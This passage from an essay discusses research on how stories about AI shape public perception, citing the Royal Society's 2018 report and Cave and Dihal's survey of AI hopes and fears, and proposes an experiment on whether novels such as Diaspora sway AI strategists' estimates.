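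Researchers have also studied how AI stories affect their audiences. In *Portrayals and Perceptions of AI and Why They Matter* (2018), the Royal Society reported on workshops held with the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge. It found that popular stories in the English-speaking West focus on humanlike robots and on extreme hopes and fears, and warned that these stories could distort public debate and influence research and regulation. In 2019 Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal, who had worked on that project, surveyed 300 works of fiction and non-fiction and sorted their themes into four hopes, each with a matching fear. One pair is the hope of a life free of work and the fear of becoming redundant, both of which come true for Moravec's pensioners.

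Surveys of this kind are much better at showing which stories are available than whether a particular novel changed a decision. An experiment could test that influence better. Researchers could ask AI strategists how likely it is that digital minds would leave Earth alone, then give some of them *Diaspora*, some *Accelerando* and some a plain summary of the arguments in each, and ask again a month later. If the novel readers changed their estimates more than the summary readers did, the difference would come from the storytelling.
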